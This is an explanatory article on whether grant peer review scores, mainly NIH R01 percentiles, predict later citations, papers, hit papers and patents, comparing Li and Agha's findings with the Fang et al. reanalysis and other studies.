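# How well grant peer review scores predict later research impact

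## How are grant proposals scored, and how can a score be tested as a forecast?

In grant peer review, research funders ask outside experts to judge written proposals before deciding which ones to fund. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council had combined budgets of almost $40 billion in 2014, and most of that money went to researchers whose applications a committee of experts had vetted (Li and Agha, 2015, *Big names or big ideas*). Reviewers usually express their judgement as a number, which is partly a prediction that one project, if funded, will matter more than another. Predictive validity is how well a score given before the research agrees with an outcome measured after it. It has seldom been tested, considering how much money depends on peer review. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review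 Validity Via Impact Measures*, found only 48 studies, about half of them American.

Much of the evidence comes from NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, which has records of scores and outcomes for well over 100,000 grants. It therefore helps to know its scoring procedure in some detail.

### One application at NIH

In a hypothetical example, a scientist applies for an R01, NIH's main grant for a single research project, which the holder can later compete to renew. NIH sends the application to a study section, a standing panel of scientists in the field, and assigns at least three members to read it closely and write critiques. Each of them gives it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. In this example, three reviewers give it 2, 2 and 4.

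These scores are forecasts by definition. NIH's (2025) orientation slides for reviewers define "overall impact" as the likelihood that the project will exert a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field. Reviewers also score the importance of the research and its rigor and feasibility separately, but the overall score is not an average of the two. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute (NIAID), reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit. The orientation slides add that the importance score limits how good the overall score can be, so excellent methods cannot make up for a minor question. Since January 2025, reviewers have not scored the applicant's expertise and resources numerically, but mark them as appropriate or describe what is lacking. NIH (2023) said this change was meant to limit the influence of reputation. Any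 study with a long follow-up must cover grants that panels scored before the change.

The panel then meets. It normally discusses only the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores, and this one is among them. A discussion generally lasts 10 to 15 minutes, according to *First-Level Peer Review*, an archived guide to the procedure, and members who were not assigned the application skim it while they listen and ask questions. Everyone then votes privately, having seen the assigned reviewers' scores. If 25 votes average 2.24, NIH rounds this to 2.2 and multiplies by ten, which gives an overall impact score of 22. Those votes are far from 25 independent readings, since most of the voters know the proposal mainly through what three colleagues said about it.

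Some panels score more generously than others, and reviewers tend to give better scores over the years, a drift known as "priority score creep". NIH converts R01 scores into percentiles to correct for both, according to NIAID's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*. An application's percentile is its rank, from 0 to 100, among those reviewed by the same panel, and lower is better. The ranking covers the panel's last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NINDS, the neurology institute. It includes applications without a score, which are ranked last, according to the archived *Comparison of Success Rates to Percentile Paylines*. If those three meetings covered 200 applications and 23 of them scored better than this one, its percentile would be about 12.

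Funding is decided in the second stage. Staff at the NIH institute that would pay for the work read the scores and critiques and draw up a funding plan, which goes to an advisory council of scientists and sometimes other public representatives. NIAID's *Second-Level Review* describes the council's job as looking at special cases, such as unresolved concerns about human subjects. The council does not judge the science again, and it generally approves the remaining applications as a group in a single vote, as NIH staff explained in a podcast. Its approval is only a recommendation to the institute's director, who makes the decision, according to the Center for Scientific Review (2022), the NIH office that runs most of the panels.

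NIH institutes used to differ in how closely their directors followed percentile scores. About half set a payline, the percentile score up to which a funder normally pays for applications, and made exceptions in special cases. The others weighed scores along with their own priorities from the start. NIH (2025) told all institutes to stop relying on paylines from January 2026. The first stage of review has also changed because of a backlog of applications. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, and the middle third goes forward with written critiques but no overall score. Institutes may still fund applications in that middle third, but the resulting grants can't be used to test how well scores predict impact.

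Other funders differ in the scale they use and in what they report. Gallo and Glisson analysed an unnamed biomedical programme that rates scientific merit from 1 to 5. The National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the Department of Agriculture do not release an overall score, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), which cites their practice in support of a proposal to withhold NIH's scores and report three broad categories. With categories, an analyst can test whether the top group did better than the next one, but cannot test the order within a group.

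### Linking a score to what came of it

Testing the forecast requires a score recorded before the research began, an outcome measured well afterwards, and a way to link the two. The usual link is the acknowledgements section of a paper, where authors name the grants that supported their work. Li and Agha took 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 and searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for publications that acknowledged each grant within five years of its approval. They then counted the citations those papers had received by 2013.

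The link between grants and papers is usable but imperfect. A paper that acknowledges four grants may count towards all four, and one that appears in the sixth year counts towards none. The bigger problem is that a rejected proposal has no grant number to acknowledge, so a researcher who wants to know what became of it usually has to follow the applicant, who may by then be working on something else.

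Testing a score as a forecast also requires choosing an outcome to compare it with. The simplest is the number of papers a grant produces, but this count gives a minor note the same weight as a landmark paper. It is most useful for identifying grants that produced no papers. Gallo and Glisson examined 227 awards, each worth about $1 million over four years. A third produced no publications, and half of those had scored 1.9 or better on a scale where 1 is best.

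Citations are a better measure of influence, but other factors affect them too. Papers are cited more if they have more co-authors, appear in prestigious journals or report positive results. Citation rates also differ between fields, and older papers have had more time to be cited. Lindner and Nakamura, quoted by Gallo and Glisson, reject citation analyses altogether as tests of peer review, partly because exaggerated or invalid results often attract more citations than sound ones. Their objection is fair when citations are treated as a measure of truth, but rejecting them altogether seems too strong when the question is whether reviewers can foresee influence, which is what NIH asks of them. Some analysts also divide citations by the size of the grant, which measures value for money instead. This choice can change the result. In data from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, analysts found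 a correlation with review scores only when they did not divide by grant size.

Citations are also very unevenly spread. The median grant in Li and Agha's data gathered 116 citations, while the mean was 291, so a minority of grants accounts for much of the total. This is one reason to count hit papers, which are the most cited papers of their year, usually the top 5%, 1% or 0.1%. Another is that hit papers are closer to what funders hope for. But they are rare, so a test needs a very large number of grants, and it will miss work whose importance the field recognises late.

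Patents measure the commercial promise of research. Li and Agha counted patents that cite an NIH grant directly and patents that cite a paper the grant supported. But useful research, such as a better surgical routine or a basic finding about cells, may never lead to a patent.

Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, told a webinar held by NIH (2026) that the agency measures its success by improved health and not by papers alone. But a new treatment draws on a large body of earlier work, and nobody has a good way to divide the credit for it among individual grants. So researchers count what they can. Of the 48 studies, 69% used publication or citation data, and only a quarter used more than one kind of measure.

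### Ten invented grants

A small example makes the statistics in this literature easier to follow. Suppose a funder paid for ten projects and counted their citations some years later.

| Grant | Percentile score | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 130 |
| B | 8 | 60 |
| C | 12 | 200 |
| D | 16 | 40 |
| E | 20 | 120 |
| F | 24 | 90 |
| G | 28 | 30 |
| H | 32 | 110 |
| I | 36 | 20 |
| J | 40 | 50 |

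Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no such pattern. Here it is −0.49. The minus sign is good news for the reviewers, because a low percentile score is a good one. (Some authors flip the scale so that a successful forecast comes out positive.)

The square of the correlation is the share of variance explained, or how much of the spread in citations a straight line through the scores accounts for. In the invented example it is 24%, and everything else, including luck, accounts for the other 76%. The meaning of a published figure depends on what the analysts plotted. Gallo and Glisson report a similar 23% for their 227 awards, but they related each score to the proportion of grants at that score that yielded no papers. Averaging over groups hides most of the scatter between individual grants, so a figure for single grants would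 almost certainly be lower.

AUC suits outcomes that either happen or don't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If success means more than 100 citations, A, C, E and H succeeded and the other six failed. The success has the better score in 17 of the 24 possible pairs of one success and one failure, so the AUC is 0.71.

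Suppose the funder's budget had run out at the 20th percentile, so that only A to E were funded and had outcomes to measure. The correlation among those five is −0.10, from which an analyst might conclude that the reviewers could hardly tell one project from another, even though the reviewers and their scores are the same as before. This weakening of a correlation when outcomes are visible only for a narrow band of scores is called range restriction, and it is severe in real data. The average percentile score among Li and Agha's funded grants was 14.2, and only about 1% had scored worse than 50. Corrections exist, but they rely on assumptions about proposals that nobody funded. The few poorly scored grants that do get funded also distort the results, because somebody at the institute chose them for a reason. They are probably better than the typical proposal with that score, and they make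 poor scores look less informative than they are.

Reliability is the extent to which different reviewers or panels give the same proposal the same score. It is separate from how well scores predict outcomes, and it can be measured without waiting for those outcomes. If a second panel agreed with the first on eight of the ten grants but swapped C and H, the two panels' scores would correlate at 0.70. But the second panel's scores would correlate with citations at only −0.20, because one of the swapped grants was the most cited of the ten. When outcomes are this skewed and the sample is small, a single disagreement can greatly change how well the scores predict citations.

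Low reliability also limits how well scores can predict outcomes. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If two panels' scores correlate at 0.25, we should not expect either panel's scores to correlate with later citations above 0.5, even if citations are measured perfectly. The final NIH score also does not show how much reviewers initially disagreed. At the same NIH webinar, Jon Lorsch, the deputy director for extramural research, pointed out that an application with initial scores of 3, 3 and 3 and another with 1, 3 and 6 can both receive a final score of 30.

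### Three questions that get mixed up

Studies of whether peer review works may test whether scores pick out the better projects, whether funding raises a researcher's output, or whether reviewers add anything to the applicant's record. The answers can differ. For example, a funder that chose at random among competent applicants would have no skill in picking projects, but its grants might still do a lot of good by paying for laboratories and students.

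The easiest comparison, between people who won a grant and people who didn't, cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of money. If the winners publish more afterwards, the panel may have chosen well, the money may have helped, or both. Gallo and Glisson found at least some sign of validity in 91% of the studies that had an unfunded comparison group and in 71% of those without one. This difference is what one would expect if the effect of money makes reviewers look more accurate in the first group, but the two sets of studies also differ in other ways, and the evidence that a particular grant raises its holder's output is unclear. Li and Agha avoided this problem by looking only at funded grants, so a link between better scores and better outcomes in their sample cannot come simply from having been funded. However, excluding unfunded applications narrows the range of scores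 in the sample, a problem known as range restriction.

The applicant's record is harder to deal with. Past citations are among the strongest predictors of future citations, and reviewers can see them. Suppose A, C, E and H in the table all came from laboratories whose earlier papers were already famous. Someone with a citation database and no scientific training could then have picked all four and done better than the panel. Li and Agha use the term "value-added" for the predictive power that scores still have after adjusting for this kind of information. They compare grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and adjust for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, previous grants, degrees, experience and institution.

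The adjustment can understate or overstate how much reviewers learn from reading a proposal. If they read it carefully and correctly conclude that the applicant with the stronger record also has the better idea, the method attributes that insight to the record. If they know from conference gossip that a laboratory is about to publish something important, the method attributes that knowledge to their reading of the proposal, because no database contains the gossip.

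## Do better-scored grants produce more-cited research?

Better-scored grants do produce more-cited research on average, at least among the grants that NIH funded. Li and Agha (2015) found that grants received about 2% fewer citations for each percentile point worse they scored. Most of that difference remained when they compared applicants with similar records. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed three quarters of the same grants and concluded that scores poorly predicted which ones would do well. The two teams' estimates are compatible, and the teams disagree mostly about how accurate a forecast must be to be useful.

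### Comparing like with like

Li and Agha used Poisson regression, a standard method for outcomes that are counts. In their version, each extra percentile point changes the expected number of citations by a fixed percentage:

expected citations = exp(β × percentile score + effects of the control variables)

With no control variables, β was −0.0203, or about 2% fewer citations for each point the score worsens. The paper mostly reports results for a score one standard deviation worse, which is 10.17 points in its sample, or roughly the distance from the 5th percentile to the 15th. Since exp(−0.0203 × 10.17) is about 0.81, a score that much worse predicts 18.6% fewer citations.

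They then ran the regression five more times, each time adding controls to the ones already there. The table gives the change in citations and papers for a score one standard deviation worse. (The figures in the rows for degrees and earlier NIH grants follow from the coefficients in their paper.)

| What Li and Agha held constant | Citations | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18.6% | −14.6% |
| Review panel, year and NIH institute | −19.6% | −8.8% |
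| Also the applicant's earlier papers and citations | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| Also degrees and years since the last degree | −15.4% | −7.5% |
| Also earlier NIH grants | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| Also institution, gender and ethnicity | −14.8% | −7.3% |

Comparing grants within one panel and year removes the effects of a grant's age and field on its citations. Li and Agha gave each of 3,858 combinations of panel and year its own baseline, and did the same for each NIH institute. With these baselines, the link between scores and the number of papers shrank by about two fifths, so much of it had reflected differences between fields and periods. The link between scores and citations became slightly stronger.

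Controlling for the applicant's publication record changed the citation estimate the most, shrinking β from −0.0215 to −0.0162. Li and Agha counted each applicant's papers from the previous five years, the citations those papers had received by the date of the review, and how many were hit papers. They counted first- and last-author papers separately to get closer to the applicant's own ideas. About a quarter of what the scores predicted could therefore be explained by the applicant's publication record, which anyone could have looked up. Li and Agha credit most of the rest to peer review.

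The remaining controls test whether prestige explains the link between scores and citations. Established scientists may receive credit whatever the quality of their latest work, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. If famous applicants got good scores and many citations because they were famous, controlling for career length, earlier grants and institutional rank should have weakened the link, but these controls barely changed it. Li and Agha also use earlier NIH grants as a proxy for skill at writing proposals. This seems a weak test, since everyone in the sample had written at least one winning proposal.

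Li and Agha argue that prestige is not the main reason scores predict citations, because the prestige they could measure made so little difference. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on how well the controls capture an applicant's record. When they used a much more detailed publication history, which covered ten years as well as five and sorted each measure into 25 bins, the estimate dropped from 1.6% to 1.3% fewer citations per percentile point. A still better measure might lower it further, but it would have to be much better to remove the link altogether.

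The results for newcomers are more persuasive, because reviewers have less of a reputation to go on and their scores still predicted citations about as well. Among applicants who had never led an NIH grant, a score one point worse was associated with 1.43% fewer citations, compared with 1.46% among those who had. Among researchers within ten years of their last degree, the figure was 1.55%, compared with 1.41% among more senior researchers. Scores predicted citations somewhat better for renewals (1.8% per point) than for new projects (1.3%), which makes sense because reviewers have more to judge when work is already under way.

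Li and Agha also controlled for the dollars awarded, in case better-scored grants received bigger budgets and the extra money produced the extra citations. The estimate did not change. Because some researchers forget to acknowledge a grant, they also tried counting every paper that the lead scientist published in the next five years. The link weakened to 1.0% per point, as one would expect if the count now included papers unrelated to the proposal. Following the acknowledged papers for ten years instead of five made almost no difference.

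### Steepest at the top

A single percentage for the whole range of scores doesn't show how the relationship varies between good and poor scores. To examine this, Li and Agha first predicted each grant's citations from all their variables except its score. They then drew a smooth curve showing how the difference between actual and predicted citations changed with the score. The method fits a separate line around each grant, using at most the nearest fifth of the sample, so grants with very poor scores cannot affect the curve among those with good scores.

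The curve falls from the best scores to about the 50th percentile, most steeply at the very best scores. Beyond the 50th percentile it turns upwards, but the only grants there are the few that NIH staff funded as exceptions. Li and Agha also repeated their regression on the roughly 76,000 grants with a percentile of 15 or better. In that group, each additional percentile point went with 2.9% fewer citations, nearly double the figure for the whole sample. NIH funded almost 93% of the applications in that range, so staff choices among them had little effect on the result.

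The raw data look much messier than these percentages suggest. Li and Agha plotted each grant as a dot, with its percentile score on the horizontal axis and its citations on the vertical axis. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, takes the greater number of dots in the top left corner than in the bottom right as a sign that grants with better scores gathered more citations. But most funded grants have good scores, so most of the dots would be on the left even if scores were unrelated to citations. The regressions avoid this problem by comparing average citations at different scores, but they show very little about how far individual grants fall from those averages.

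### The same grants, a different verdict

Fang and colleagues were mainly concerned with that scatter. They argued that the full sample was a poor guide to current funding decisions because it included grants whose scores would no longer be competitive. NIH institutes seldom funded applications beyond the 20th percentile, and some had paylines near the 10th. A funder needs to know whether scores can rank the good applications, since any competent panel can spot the bad ones. So they obtained the dataset from Li and from Richard Nakamura at NIH, and kept the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better.

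Within this group, each additional percentile point meant 9.6 fewer citations on average, but the scores explained only 0.78% of the variance in citations. Fang and colleagues also tried a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and can fit curves and thresholds that a straight line would miss. It still explained only about 1%.

They then called a grant a success if it had at least 128 citations, which split the group in half. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than a coin toss. The average percentile score was 9.2 in the more-cited half and 9.9 in the other. Even a perfect score guaranteed little. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 334 produced no citations at all, or about one in six. (The five-year window may have missed some of their papers.)

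The AUC in this test doesn't account for how far a grant's citations are above or below the median. A grant with 130 citations counts as much as one with 5,000, so the test can't show whether reviewers are better at spotting very highly cited grants.

Fang and colleagues found a clear citation advantage only for grants with a percentile of 2 or better, and concluded that scores could not discriminate between the 3rd percentile and the 20th. Their test cannot support so strong a conclusion. They marked a score as different only if its grants had significantly more citations than the grants at every worse score, including the next one. If the grants were spread evenly over the 21 whole-number scores, each score would have about 4,900 grants. The standard deviation of citations in Li and Agha's full sample is 574, so the difference between two such groups would have a standard error of about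 12 citations. An average difference of 9.6 citations between neighbouring scores would therefore usually fail the test, even if citations declined steadily to the 20th percentile. Li and Agha's curve does keep falling through this range, although less steeply than among the best scores.

Some of the correlation could also be spurious. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while paylines became stricter. Later grants would therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, regardless of the reviewers' skill. This could affect the 9.6 figure, which isn't adjusted for award year. It can't explain Li and Agha's main result, because the link with citations did not weaken when they compared grants from the same year.

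They also worry that NIH often funds exceptions to the payline late in the year and with reduced budgets, which might harm the research. They cite a US government audit that classed 13% of the R01 applications funded from 2003 to 2007 as exceptions. Li and Agha put the share funded out of order at less than 3%, and their estimate of the link between scores and research outcomes stayed the same when they controlled for award size.

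### How both results can be true

A correlation depends on the slope of the line and also on how widely the points are scattered around it. For a straight line, the formula is:

correlation = slope × spread of scores ÷ spread of citations

In the reanalysis, the slope is −9.6 citations per point, and the standard deviation of the scores is about 5.6 points. If we take the standard deviation of citations from the full sample, 574, the correlation is −9.6 × 5.6 ÷ 574, or about −0.09. The scores therefore explain a little under 1% of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation), in line with the 0.78% that Fang and colleagues reported.

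Their slope is about as steep as Li and Agha's. The average grant in the full sample had 291 citations, so a drop of 9.6 citations per point is about 3%, close to the 2.9% that Li and Agha found among grants at the 15th percentile or better. With 100,000 grants, even a weak relationship can be measured precisely, and this slope is about 28 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

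A funder that chose 1,000 grants at the 5th percentile over 1,000 at the 15th could expect about 96 more citations per grant, or 96,000 in total. The standard error of the difference in averages would be about 26 citations, so the better-scored group would almost certainly receive more citations. A funder choosing between two applications, one at each percentile, could expect the same 96 extra citations on average. But single grants commonly differ by several hundred citations for reasons unrelated to their scores, so the application at the 15th percentile would often receive more citations.

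So the share of variance explained is a poor measure of what a funder gains from ranking its applications, though it describes an individual applicant's situation well. A scientist who misses the payline by two points learns very little about how the project would have turned out, and Fang and colleagues are right that scores cannot justify much confidence in any single decision near the line.

### Citations or their logarithms

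In *What does peer review know?*, part of a running review of innovation research, Clancy's best guess is that the verdicts also differ because one analysis models raw citation counts and the other uses a logarithmic scale. He prefers logarithms for data this skewed, and so favours Li and Agha's approach, though he thinks both analyses show scores to be fairly uninformative. Li and Agha also published a comment on the reanalysis.

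An invented example shows how measuring citations on a logarithmic scale can change the result. Suppose five grants have percentile scores of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, where lower is better, and receive 400, 200, 100, 1,600 and 25 citations. The citations follow the reviewers' ranking except for the grant at the 14th percentile, which receives the most. The correlation between score and raw citation counts is 0.16, which suggests that the reviewers got the ranking slightly backwards. With the logarithm of citations, the correlation is −0.35, which suggests a moderately good forecast. The results differ because the most-cited grant outweighs the other four in the raw counts, and taking logarithms reduces its influence.

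The second number is not obviously the better one for a funder. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10 citations to 20 counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000, which is useful for testing whether reviewers can rank typical projects. But a funder that wants the most influence for its money should care about total citations, and in this example the reviewers gave a poor score to the grant that produced most of them.

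Li and Agha use Poisson regression, which applies the logarithm to the expected number of citations rather than to each grant's count. Taking the logarithm of each count would exclude grants with no citations, because zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression keeps these grants in the sample and estimates the percentage change in average citations, to which highly cited grants still contribute a great deal.

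Clancy's explanation is at most partial, because Li and Agha also ran the analysis in levels. They found 5.3 fewer citations for each percentile point with no controls and 4.1 fewer with all controls, both far beyond what chance would produce. Using the 5.3 in the same formula as before, with the full sample's standard deviations of 10.17 for scores and 574 for citations, again gives a correlation of about 0.09, which means scores explain just under 1% of the variance in citations. If Li and Agha had reported the share of variance explained in levels, their headline number would have been almost the same as the reanalysis's.

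This also counts against the idea that uncompetitive grants created Li and Agha's result. Fang and colleagues stressed that the original sample included grants beyond the 40th percentile. The blog Nintil finds this explanation implausible because the relationship is visible in Li and Agha's charts without those grants, and because each point on their curves depends only on grants with nearby scores. The arithmetic supports the blog's view, since removing every grant beyond the 20th percentile barely changes the correlation. The slope is steeper among the remaining grants, which offsets the narrower range of scores.

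### Why smaller studies disagree

Before Li and Agha, analysts had worked with much smaller samples, usually from a single programme, and several found no link between scores and later output. Fang and colleagues cite two such studies from NIH. Jeremy Berg (2013) looked at more than 400 renewal grants at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences and found no correlation between percentile scores and the number of papers. Danthi and colleagues (2014) studied 1,492 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and found that scores did not correlate with papers or citations, even after correcting for many other variables.

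A third study, *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* by Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), found a moderate correlation for the 227 awards that Gallo and Glisson later used in their review. All of these studies cover only funded grants, which are a small part of what reviewers score. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura count 45,874 new R01 applications in 2007 and 2008 alone.

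Sample size explains some of the disagreement. The last column of the table gives the approximate smallest correlation that would be statistically significant at each sample size.

| Study | Funded grants | Reported link with better scores | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Agha | 137,215 | More citations and papers | 0.005 |
| Fang and colleagues | 102,740 | More citations, but under 1% of variance | 0.006 |
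| Danthi and colleagues | 1,492 | None | 0.05 |
| Berg | Over 400 | None with papers | 0.10 |
| Gallo and colleagues | 227 | More citations | 0.13 |

If the true correlation is about 0.09, a study of 400 grants would miss it more often than not, and Clancy thinks associations this weak show up reliably only in samples of thousands. Berg's result is therefore weak evidence against the larger studies. It may not be a clear negative either, since Gallo and colleagues describe work from the same institute as having found a modest correlation with citation measures.

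The heart, lung and blood study is harder to dismiss because, with 1,492 grants, it should have had a more than 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09. The link between scores and citations may be weaker in cardiovascular research. Gallo and colleagues note that citations varied more in that institute's data than in their own, which makes any link harder to detect. The choice of outcome may also matter, since dividing citations by grant size changes the result in this institute's data. None of this fully explains the study's result, which is a reason not to assume that the NIH-wide average holds in every field.

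The positive result from Gallo and colleagues needs a closer look because their main figure is much higher than those from NIH. The 805 papers listed in grant holders' required final reports had received 20,313 citations by 2014. Gallo and colleagues adjusted the citation counts for each paper's age and grouped grants with identical scores, which made 21 groups of one to 30 grants. Scores explained 44% of the variance between the groups' average citations.

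This figure is for group averages, so it can't be compared with the NIH figures for single grants. But the team also compared individual grants that scored 1.7 or better with those that scored 1.8 or worse, on a scale where 1 is best. The better-scored grants had significantly more citations. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, or 3% of the variance. With so few grants, the margin of error runs from about 0.05 to 0.3, so the result is consistent with the 0.09 from NIH.

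Even this link may come partly from pooling eight years of awards. Between 1999 and 2006, the programme's average scores improved and its average citations per grant rose, so an award from 2006 would tend to have both a better score and more citations than one from 1999, even if reviewers could not predict which projects within a given year would succeed. Gallo and colleagues think the applications got better as more people applied. They may be right, but a comparison within each year, like Li and Agha's, would have removed the need to settle this.

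Gallo and colleagues also suggest three reasons their programme may have produced better forecasts. It assembled new panels each year to suit the applications, whereas NIH uses standing panels. It also treated every application as new, while NIH let applicants revise and resubmit. A resubmitted proposal may get a better score because the applicant did what the reviewers asked, which could hide the reviewers' first and perhaps more accurate opinion of the idea. Finally, they say the programme funded applications with worse scores, which gave them a wider range of scores to compare. Nintil doubts this last explanation, since by 2006 the programme funded only 8% of its applications. All three explanations are plausible, but the margin of error is so wide that the programme's forecasts may not have been better at all.

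The team also removed one grant before running these tests because they considered it an outlier that could create a false trend. It had scored 1.3, among the best in the programme, and had far more citations than any other. Nintil objects that such grants are the whole point of funding research. Citations were still very uneven across the remaining grants, with 30% of them accounting for 89% of the citations.

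## Can reviewers pick out breakthroughs in advance?

Averages can mislead a funder that hopes for breakthroughs, because citations are very unevenly spread. If they roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median of 116 and mean of 291 in Li and Agha's sample imply that only about a quarter of grants received more citations than the mean, and that the top tenth received about half of all citations. Li and Agha found about 15% fewer citations for a score one standard deviation worse. This could be because worse-scored grants all do slightly less well, or because most do just as well but fewer become big successes. Counting hit papers helps to distinguish between these explanations.

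### Hit papers and patents

Li and Agha repeated their regression with the number of highly cited papers as the outcome, keeping all their controls for field, year and the applicant's record. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 16.0% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, 19.1% fewer in the top 1% and 22.1% fewer in the top 0.1%. Papers in the top 0.1% are rare, but the estimate for them is still fairly precise, with a margin of error from about 18% to 26%.

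The difference grows as the papers get rarer, and Li and Agha take this as evidence that reviewers reward projects with the potential for very high impact. The pattern would fit about as well if reviewers were slightly right about projects in general and had no special ability to spot breakthroughs. Li and Agha's other estimates imply that worse-scored grants produced about 7% fewer papers, and that each paper received about 8% fewer citations. Small shifts have their largest proportional effects at the extremes, just as a slight rise in average height greatly increases the number of people over two metres tall. If citations per paper follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.3 in natural logarithms, these two shifts alone would mean about 19% fewer papers in the top 5%, 22% fewer in the top 1% and 26% fewer in the top 0.1%.

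Patent results were similar, with grants scored one standard deviation worse having 14% fewer patents, whether counting patents that cite the grant directly or those that cite one of its papers. Li and Agha think the true difference is larger, because many grants had not yet had time to lead to a patent. Private firms hold most of the patents that cite a grant's papers, so this result is some evidence that reviewers can predict whether research will be useful outside universities, as well as how popular it will be with academics.

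Scores did not help to screen out weak papers. Better-scored grants produced more papers overall, including slightly more in the bottom half by citations. Li and Agha found no clear link between a grant's score and its number of papers in the bottom fifth.

Scores help predict hit papers mostly among the best-scored grants. Li and Agha's smoothed curves predict that a grant with a percentile near 0 will produce 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than one near the 10th percentile, but that a grant at the 20th percentile will produce only 0.0004 more than one at the 30th. Across 1,000 grants, the first difference amounts to about 50 papers and the second to less than one.

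### Twice the usual chance

The average grant produces about 0.05 top-0.1% papers, so Clancy reads an extra 0.05 as meaning that the best-scored proposals are twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to yield one. This assumes that grants at the 10th percentile do about as well as the average grant, which seems reasonable because the average percentile is 14.2. But the estimate comes from the extreme end of a smoothed curve. The regression over the whole range of scores implies only about 28% more top-0.1% papers for a score ten points better, so a factor of two can apply only to the very best scores.

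Clancy doesn't think a factor of two is high. He suggests that if peer review were really accurate, the top proposal might be about ten times as likely as an average one to produce a hit. That benchmark is a guess, since nobody knows how well anyone could predict breakthroughs from proposals.

Suppose a funder supports 1,000 grants, and reviewers put 100 of them in a top group. Each grant outside that group has a 5% chance of producing a top-0.1% paper, in line with Li and Agha's average of about one such paper for every 20 grants. The table shows how many grants would produce such a paper if the top group's chance were the same, twice as high or ten times as high.

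| Chance of success in the top group | Successes among the top 100 | Successes among the other 900 | Share from the other 900 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no skill) | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 10% (twice the usual) | 10 | 45 | 82% | 0.54 |
| 50% (ten times the usual) | 50 | 45 | 47% | 0.74 |

A funder that could afford only 100 grants would double its successes by choosing the top group in the second row. But a funder that already supported all 1,000 would lose 45 of its 55 successes if it kept only that group. Even with the skill Clancy has in mind, almost half of the successes would come from the other 900 grants, because there are so many of them.

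### Why another study found almost no skill

Lauer and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, got a much less favourable result. They analysed 6,873 new cardiovascular R01 grants that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1980 and 2011. They looked at top-10% papers, which are cited more often than 90% of papers of the same type, topic and year. Better scores were modestly associated with more of these papers, but the AUC was only 0.52 (margin of error 0.51 to 0.53). Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes this as a test of whether a grant produced any top-decile paper.

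A top-10% paper is a much more ordinary achievement than a top-0.1% paper. The grants in this sample produced 62,468 papers, and 13,507 of them (22%) reached the top 10%. On average, each grant produced about nine papers, two of them in the top 10%. If success means having at least one top-10% paper, the test can't show whether reviewers foresaw the exceptional grants.

The choice of statistic also explains much of the gap between the two studies. In the worked example, the AUC is only 0.54 when the top group has twice the usual chance of success, and it would drop to 0.52 if that group had 50 grants instead of 100. Fang and colleagues also got an AUC of 0.54 for above-median citations, using a subset of Li and Agha's grants. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore compatible with a real advantage for a small group at the top, although it doesn't prove there is one.

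The samples also differ. Lauer and colleagues studied one field and left out renewals. Renewals made up 44% of Li and Agha's grants, and scores predicted citations somewhat better for them.

The two studies also accounted for money differently, which matters because the better-scored cardiovascular grants had larger budgets. When Lauer and colleagues divided the number of top-10% papers by the millions of dollars spent, they found no association with scores. Li and Agha held the size of the award constant, and their estimate for citations did not change. The two methods can give different results if output grows more slowly than budgets. Suppose an ordinary project receives $1 million and produces two top-10% papers, while a better project receives $2 million and produces three. Reviewers who scored the second project higher would be right, even though it produced only 1.5 top-10% papers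 per million dollars, compared with two for the first.

Lauer and colleagues conclude that the conflicting findings on NIH scores largely reflect differences in the questions and outcomes studied, and the arithmetic above supports this conclusion. Both studies also include only funded grants. Wang points out that funders often renegotiate a project after review, so the project that produced the papers may differ from the one the reviewers scored.

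### Are highly cited papers breakthroughs?

Two papers can receive similar numbers of citations for very different reasons. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA replaced a rival model, while a paper from the Human Genome Project added to a large body of existing work. Researchers use the disruption index to try to measure this difference. Funk and Owen-Smith devised it for patents in 2017, and Wu and colleagues first applied it to scientific papers in 2019, according to Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* The idea is that a paper has displaced its predecessors if later authors cite it without also citing the works in its reference list. The formula is:

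disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The disruption index is (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. It ranges from −1, for a paper that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that fully displaces it. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 120 cite only its references, the score is 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) gives scores of 0.96 for the DNA paper and −0.017 for the genome paper.

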